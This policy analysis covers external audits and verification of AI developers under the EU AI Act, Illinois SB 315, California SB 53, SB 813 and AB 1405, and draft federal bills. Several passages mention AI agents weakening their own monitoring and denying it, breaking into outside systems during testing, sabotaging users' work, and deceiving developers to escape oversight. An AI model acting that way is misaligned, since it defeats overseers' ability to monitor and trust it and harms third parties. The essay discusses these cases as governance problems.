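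Notified bodies may be in short supply when that happens. Each body needs a designation under the AI Act, and the Omnibus introduces codes that show which kinds of AI it is competent to assess. To avoid delays in product approval, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in them too, if their existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some of these bodies may not have the expertise to assess AI, even if they know the products that contain it well.

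The Omnibus also confirms a grace period. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A provider with a weak system therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

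### General-purpose models

None of these procedures certifies a general-purpose model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, and a provider needs no certificate or examination by a notified body before releasing one. Providers have separate duties, including documenting their models and, for those with the greatest risks, testing them and reporting serious incidents. Only the Commission supervises these providers, through its AI Office, and it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

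According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show how they meet their duties. Following the code does not, however, give them a presumption of conformity.

A general model can still end up inside a system that needs an assessment. Suppose a small company uses a frontier developer's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company is the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it, although it did not train the model and cannot inspect it. The Omnibus requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access it will give. The company can test the rankings thoroughly, but it has to trust the supplier on almost everything about how the model came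 to behave as it does.

The AI Office also supervises most high-risk systems that a frontier developer builds on its own model and sells. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, for instance because it recognises emotions, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and loses the task if it does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it.

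## Illinois: a yearly outside audit required by law

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a version of the auditor's report. Like the European Union, it will still let developers release a general-purpose model without an outside examination first. Governor JB Pritzker signed the audit requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

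### Which developers it binds

The act defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of danger. A developer funded by investors could train one of the world's most capable models without needing an audit, as long as its revenue stayed below the threshold. It would still have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

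The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't cover a biased hiring system, however many applicants it harms, although the EU's AI Act treats such a system as high-risk.

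### What the auditor examines

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protections that then apply, the security of unreleased model weights, and the response to incidents. The framework must also cover models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer following ISO/IEC 42001 might never have written a rule about agents that switch off their monitors, but the Illinois law will require it to at least address the subject.

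However, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The legislature set no thresholds of its own and no minimum quality for the protections.

The audit covers section 10 of the act. Besides the framework, the auditor must check whether the developer published the required report with each new model and sent the state summaries of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer announces that its tests found no dangerous abilities, the auditor may therefore have to look at the tests.

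The compulsory audit does not cover the duty in section 15 to report critical safety incidents, although the auditor can check whether the developer followed its own incident procedures. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. OpenAI's breach of the Australian data portal would probably not have qualified, because it apparently caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The agent that weakened its own monitoring and then denied it is a closer case. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which OpenAI could have disputed.

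### Competence, conflicts and access

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired two such specialists for an earlier project could argue that it qualified. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter on this point because it sets minimum experience for the individual auditors. Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor without requiring a government to approve the candidates first.

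The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for AI safety. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes a representative of the trade group TechNet, who complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop standards and expertise.

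Dubai's financial centre had only one accredited outside certifier more than two years after its AI regulation came into force. Illinois may find auditors faster because it doesn't require accreditation. A greater danger than a shortage is that many firms will offer audits without knowing how to do them.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act does not specify whether an auditor's sale of other services to the developer counts as a financial interest, and it does not limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer.

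The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for model weights or tests involving weapons, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The act does not expressly mention interviewing staff or running tests on the models, so a careful auditor would put both in her contract.

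### The report and who may read it

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. If there are material deviations, the report must explain them and recommend improvements. An Illinois auditor who returns the following year will therefore have to judge her own advice, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 auditors are not allowed to recommend solutions.

The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not define "internal controls". The auditor must list the participants, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which requiring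 a signature improved results.

The signed report resembles a certificate, but an unfavorable report has no automatic consequences. A developer that has broken half of its promises can keep selling its models while the attorney general decides whether to sue.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. The act gives the auditor no right to object to the redactions.

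As DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. If officials ask for access, the developer must provide the report "with redactions". The legislature apparently expected officials to hold unredacted copies sometimes, since it exempted such copies from freedom-of-information requests. A developer could hand one over voluntarily, and the attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

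It is strange that a private firm can read about a failed safety test in full while the agency that would respond to a disaster may see only a blacked-out paragraph. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can violate the act by, among other things, skipping the audit, making false statements, failing to report a critical incident or failing to follow its own framework.

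The maximum fine for a first offence, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so a developer could save as much as the maximum fine by skipping its first audit. Bad publicity and the larger fine for a repeat offence are probably better deterrents.

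The act also creates a register. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a fee. A developer doesn't have to pass any safety examination to register, though the requirement looks like a licence.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish and follow frameworks, but not to hire an auditor. The table draws on DLA Piper and on *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

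| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Time allowed to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
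| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

A California Assembly analysis describes amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but according to NYU Stern, it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own, but only if that law also requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York do not set this condition.

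### Auditing a framework that the developer wrote

The main objection to the Illinois audit is that it measures a developer against its own promises. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could promise to do four things, do all four, and still release something risky. He considers the law a huge step forward but wants outsiders to judge the models' risks too.

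NYU Stern defends the modest scope, arguing that experts still dispute how to measure safety. An auditor told to decide whether a model is "safe" would have no agreed test to apply, but she can check whether a company kept its promises. This is a good point, but how much she can check depends on what the company promised.

Suppose two developers each release six models in a year, and the same things happen at both. Outside experts test four of the six models before release. One of the four gives useful help with 30 out of 1,000 requests about making a biological weapon, and the other three help with fewer than 10. A manager signs a note accepting the risk, and the developer releases all six.

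The vague developer's framework reads: "We may ask outside experts to test our models, and we release a model only if we judge the remaining risk acceptable." The precise developer's framework reads: "Before every release, outside experts will make 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. We will not release a model that helps with more than 10."

| What the auditor finds | Conclusion for the vague developer | Conclusion for the precise developer |
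|---|---|---|
| Two models had no outside test | No deviation, because "may" makes the test optional | Two deviations |
| One model helped with 30 requests | No deviation, because a manager judged the risk acceptable | One deviation, because the limit was 10 |
| Three models helped with fewer than 10 | No deviation | No deviation, if the experts tested the versions that went on sale |

The auditor reports three deviations for the developer that made precise commitments and none for the one that made vague commitments. If a court treated the three as separate violations, the penalties could reach $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others). Both companies ran the same risk, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

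Some pressures discourage vague frameworks. A framework that describes no thresholds would probably violate section 10, and the auditor could criticise a system in which one manager can approve anything. Customers and journalists can compare published frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. I doubt these pressures outweigh the fines, but they may limit how vague a framework can get.

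Neither conclusion shows whether 10 in 1,000 is a safe limit. If people made 100,000 such requests in a year, a model exactly at the limit would help with about 1,000 of them. Without agreed safety tests, legislators would be guessing if they wrote a number into the law. That is a good reason to leave the number out, but a weaker reason to let developers write "may". A legislature could require every threshold to be measurable and every exception to have a named approver without deciding what the threshold should be. NYU Stern also wants concrete frameworks, and suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on audits and that other states set standards for the frameworks themselves.

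### What a state can check without an auditor

California has to enforce SB 53, its AI law, without audits. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

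Officials can do part of this by comparing documents. In the example, the precise developer promised an outside test before every release. SB 53 would also require it to publish, with each model, a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A California official could find the two untested models by reading the six summaries, and could also find the third deviation if a summary gave the result of 30 in 1,000. With the vague developer, the official would have nothing to compare, so Singer and colleagues are right to treat the level of detail in frameworks as an important choice for California.

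She could not discover that the experts had tested an earlier version of a model, or that staff had discarded a worse result, unless an employee came forward or there was an incident serious enough to report. SB 53 protects some employees who come forward. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. It quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach, as finding that "transparency alone is insufficient". Singer and colleagues also conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess.

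### Four levels of assurance

An auditor could read a few documents or spend a year inside the company and call either one an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What she could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off; selected documents; a few interviews | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
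| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also safety cases, decision records, samples of training logs, computing records and interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the internals of every model, all relevant staff and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
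| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet imagined | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditor relies on what the company tells her. At AAL-1, she would read the precise developer's four test reports and mostly believe them. At AAL-2, she would repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model she examined was the one on sale, and ask staff how they had really decided to release it.

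METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, provided an early example of AAL-1. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the work of people who relied on them, and rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the written assessment and agreed with the overall rating, though not with all of the reasoning. A review like this can expose a weak step in an argument, but it depends heavily on facts the company supplies, so METR's agreement is only as reliable as those facts.

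Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the group work at METR, and others work at organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. Their audit levels are still useful because they specify what each kind of audit would fail to detect, which sellers of audits have little reason to advertise.

### Why examine the whole company

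Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. The company may have an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one tested. Someone may loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may behave differently once the company connects it to tools and lets it work for hours. Protecting the product also does little good if thieves can copy the weights from the training system and run the model without safeguards.

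They want auditors to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the company's decision-making together. Hardware use can reveal a training run that the company has not mentioned. Interviews about decisions can reveal pressure to cut corners, so the auditor knows which documents to distrust.

The Illinois law partly follows this approach. A large developer's framework must apply to all of its frontier models and cover their internal use, so an auditor cannot properly examine only the flagship product. Checking whether staff followed the framework and assessing internal controls "in detail" would require roughly AAL-2 access. But the act names no level, and its standard of "reasonably necessary" access could allow a developer and an accommodating auditor to agree on something closer to AAL-1. Readers would have to infer the level of access from the report's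 description of its methods, which the developer might have redacted.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets and standardise their methods.

### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

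AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditors. At AAL-3, the auditor must account for the company's computing well enough to rule out a large secret training run. This requires reliable records linking each model to the data and computing that produced it, which are technically difficult to create. At AAL-4, the auditor must also consider that the company may have falsified the records or tampered with the chips. The chips would have to produce proof of what they had run, and auditors would take some of them apart to look for tampering.

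Auditors also need to examine a model's internals without being able to leak or steal them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried running such examinations inside protected hardware, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

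The more chips a developer has, the more accurate its computing records must be for an auditor to detect a secret training run. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Illinois starts to call a model "frontier", would use about 8% of that, a gap an auditor might notice. If the developer had a million chips, the same run would use only about 0.8%, which could easily go unnoticed among failed experiments and idle machines.

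## California and Congress: governments that approve private verifiers

Illinois law lets a developer hire any auditor that meets a loose test of competence, without official approval. Under a law passed in September 2026, California will approve some auditors itself, and two members of Congress have proposed licensing auditors nationally. Both plans borrow from a more ambitious idea called a regulatory market, in which the government sets goals, such as fewer injuries and thefts, and licenses several private bodies to pursue them. Those bodies write the detailed standards, check developers against them and compete for developers' business.

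Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed this for AI in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate. In their version, every developer must have a private regulator but can choose which one and switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. They expected private regulators to invent new methods, some using AI. For example, a private regulator might use its own AI system to read a developer's logs all day, whereas a traditional inspector would visit once a year and take a sample.

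### Ball's bargain

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a voluntary version of the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A government commission would license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry. A developer could ask one of these bodies to certify that it meets the body's published safety and security standards, and the body would audit it every year. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdrew its certificate.

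Under Ball's proposal, if a criminal used a certified developer's chatbot to defraud 1,000 pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but could not sue the developer for weak safeguards. They could sue the developer if its own agent escaped from a test and robbed them, because the proposal keeps companies liable for their own use of their models. Certification would therefore not have protected OpenAI when its agents broke into outside systems during testing.

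Ball first argues that governments cannot rely on punishing people who misuse AI. If agents let criminals commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the next 10,000. He wants to regulate companies rather than individual models because developers change their models almost weekly. He accepts that a scheme for the leading companies would miss everyone else, but replies that dangerous abilities tend to appear first at a few companies. Governing those companies would therefore show society what others will soon be able to do and give it time to prepare, though someone would still have to use that time.

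Ball's next premise is that a single government regulator would do the job badly. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who would all lobby the regulator to slow AI down. Agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and legislatures underfund them. His example is the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips. The bureau has support from both parties but is underfunded and uses outdated computers.

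Much of this applies equally to the commission that would license the private bodies. Ball responds by limiting the commission to granting and revoking licences and investigating misconduct. It could not make broad rules, so lobbyists would have less to gain from it. This deals with the lobbying better than with the shortage of expertise. The commission would have to understand a dangerous model to decide that a private body was negligent in passing it, and the FAA's failure to follow the changes to MCAS shows how hard it is to supervise somebody else's work. Ball also concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes have hired able staff, which weakens his case against government.

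The third premise is that lawsuits are a poor way to control misuse. Nobody can sue the telephone company over a caller's fraud, and Ball thinks intelligence has even more possible uses than a telephone. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, case by case. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

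The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill that offered similar protection, makes the main objection. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to keep looking for dangers, and without it a certified company has little reason to do more than the certificate requires. Ball would reply that the yearly audit keeps companies looking for dangers instead. He also suggests limits on the protection, such as applying it only to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage.

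Ball's comparisons support his proposal less than they seem to. The vaccine scheme pays injured people, whereas Ball's would leave them with a claim against a criminal they may never find. Unlike a telephone company, which does not decide what callers say, a developer trains its model to refuse some requests. And as Ball himself notes, many of the industries that enjoy this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, while his scheme would be optional.

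Ball thinks letting developers choose between certification and ordinary liability is a strength, because their choices would show which system works better. But they would show only which system suits developers. Suppose certification costs a company $3 million a year, saves it $20 million in expected damages, and leads to safety work that prevents $5 million of harm to the public. The company gains $17 million, so it will join. Victims lose about $10 million in compensation, using Ball's figure that half of the money reaches them, and avoid only $5 million of harm. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge private regulators by the number of harmful incidents at the companies they certify, which would be a much better test.

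Finally, Ball wants several private bodies to compete. One might specialise in start-ups that build agents and another in models that anyone can download, and each could try different methods. Developers could leave a body if its rules became too expensive, but they could also leave if its rules became too strict. To address the second problem, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence for negligence, every developer that body certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

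### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's Senate Bill 813 in February 2025 to set how long occupational therapists must keep their records. A month later he replaced its contents with a scheme much like Ball's. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025) would have the attorney general designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence against any resulting lawsuit unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

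This went much further than Ball did. It covered harm caused by the product itself as well as by misuse, and it protected even reckless companies. In its analysis, the Judiciary Committee describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer.

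Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers and that it was one of them. The draft would have let certifiers audit their own independence from the industry. The attorney general could reject a certifier's plan but not change it.

The committee asked for amendments, and the defence became a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care until the victim produced evidence that it had not. The bill then stalled in another committee on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50. The version that returned in January 2026 replaced the attorney general with a state commission and renamed the certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists this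 version's provisions, which no longer include legal protection. TechNet, which had also opposed the bill when it included legal protection, now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

By July the bill called for the commission to have seven members and write two levels of standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system met the minimum required by state law, and IVOs would check whether it was substantially better than that. The final version dropped the commission and both levels. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and nobody in the Senate voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

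The changes that made the bill easier to pass also removed most of the regulatory market. California will approve verifiers, but it has set no safety goals for them, and being verified gives their customers no legal protection.

### What the enacted law requires

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary and gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and what they must show. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency has to consider at least four things:

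| Criterion | What the agency considers |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment |
| Staff | Whether it employs or hires people with enough technical expertise |
| Conflicts of interest | Whether it identifies and manages them; developers may pay it at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result |
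| Independence | Whether it is free of the developer's control and doesn't depend on the developer for its operations or management |

These are sensible questions, but the law leaves the agency to decide the hard part, such as how much expertise is enough. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, which must take account of six kinds of failure: departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate records, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The 2025 draft would also have let the attorney general remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete or whose certified product had caused significant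 harm, but the final law lists neither ground. The agency could perhaps treat obsolete methods as incompetence, but an explicit rule would be better, because a method for testing AI can become obsolete within a year.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The law does not provide for a certificate either. An IVO assesses risks, and the state must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

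All that remains of the legal shield is a provision about evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore tell the jury about the audit, but the jury can still decide that the developer was careless. The provision doesn't require the system to have done well in the audit, though a developer that commissioned an audit and ignored its warnings would probably weaken its defense by mentioning it.

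The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, had asked for something close to this in 2025. They argued that courts could already consider whether a company followed a good standard, and that a company that followed a bad one should not escape liability.

### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would need to register. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives medical advice as accurately in Spanish as in English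 probably would not, unless state law required equal accuracy.

Registration is in effect a licence, but unlike IVO designation, it does not require the state to judge whether the auditor is competent. The auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any accreditations, the laws it audits against, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

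The rules are fairly strict. An auditor may not examine a system that it helped design or run. It may not assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for the client during the previous 12 months. Each report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in the evidence. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

Under the rule on jobs, an individual may not seek or accept work with the client during an audit, but may do so the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months. Dropping the wait will make it easier to recruit auditors from a small pool of experts, but it leaves a weakness in the rule, because an auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer soon after the audit may not want to annoy it.

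If accountants and accounting firms follow their own profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and on most of the report's contents, and their licensing board handles complaints. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but knowing how to audit a balance sheet is little help in judging whether a model can hide its abilities.

The registry may be expensive for its size. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency may set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small research group could not.

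### Is it too early to approve auditors?

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws, according to MLex (2026), but would prefer national rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the federal government could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, for security and for access to sensitive information, and that California could help establish the rules in the meantime.

Anthropic wants much more than California has enacted. In 2024 it favoured outside testing but thought that companies and governments should experiment before settling on rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

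Fathom remained SB 813's sponsor after the bill lost its liability shield. It compares independent verification organisations to the private board that writes American accounting standards and to the LEED green building certification scheme. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, said in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the law gives companies "a credible way to show their system safeguards work as intended". Fathom could also gain customers from the law if it still hopes to become a verifier.

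The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, argues that California is creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure for it exists. It would prefer that the state build on national and international standards, which are still developing. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* had also warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

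The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version of SB 813 unless the legislature amended it. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, when established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also complained that the commission's standards might become binding in practice without the usual rulemaking procedures. The legislature answered the first complaint by removing the commission.

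Approving auditors before anyone knows how to audit is dangerous. State approval makes a verifier look trustworthy whether or not its tests detect anything, and its methods could become standard practice simply because they came first. But the argument for waiting is somewhat circular. In a joint letter against AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and objected that it had no standards for auditors' conduct. AB 1405 sets some of those standards. If legislators must wait for qualified auditors before requiring audits, and for an industry before setting qualifications, neither the auditors nor the industry is likely to appear soon.

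The objection would have been much stronger against the 2025 draft, under which an untested verifier could have taken away a victim's right to compensation. Under the enacted law, a bad verifier mostly leads to wasted money and misplaced trust.

### Two proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to use IVOs. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license the IVOs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, each large developer would need its first audit within a year of enactment and another every six months.

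| | Ball's proposal | California's SB 813 as enacted | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifiers | A government commission | The Government Operations Agency | CAISI |
| Must developers use one? | No | No | Yes, if large |
| What the verifier judges | Whether the developer meets the verifier's own standards | The risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposed when it applied | Whether the developer obeys the act and reduces catastrophic risk enough |
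| Who gets legal protection | The developer | Nobody | The verifier |

Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO would have to judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. A company could not get a clean report by promising very little, but the verifier would have to decide, without an agreed test, how much protection is enough.

CAISI could order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident, and an IVO might have to issue a supplementary report if a model turned out to have unexpected abilities. Developers would have to show IVOs unredacted material. IVOs would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. A violation could cost $1 million for each day it continued. If a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, that would not in itself count as a critical safety incident, though it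 can under the state laws.

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois most. California's two new laws would probably remain enforceable because they regulate auditors, but auditors would have fewer state requirements to check.

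The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft. In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also require outside audits of frontier developers. It would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, transparency about frontier risks, or incident reports. MLex reported on 10 September that the bill had not advanced.

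Five days later OpenAI announced its support for parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed such a federal requirement. The support may well be sincere, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer one national audit to several state ones. Both proposals would add new duties and limit state law, so the states' protections would be at risk if Congress kept the limits and weakened the audits.

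### Studies, pilots and auditors who stay

Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia's legislature considered licensing IVOs but instead enacted SB 384 in 2026, which directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how such a system might develop. Connecticut has set up a pilot programme, and a bill in Ohio proposes IVOs.

A pilot could supply the evidence that everyone in this debate lacks. A state could take one AI system, plant ten known faults in it and its records, and ask three verifiers to examine it separately. If one found nine faults and another found two, the state would learn more about them than it could from any application form. The July version of SB 813 would have let California run voluntary pilots, but the final law omits them.

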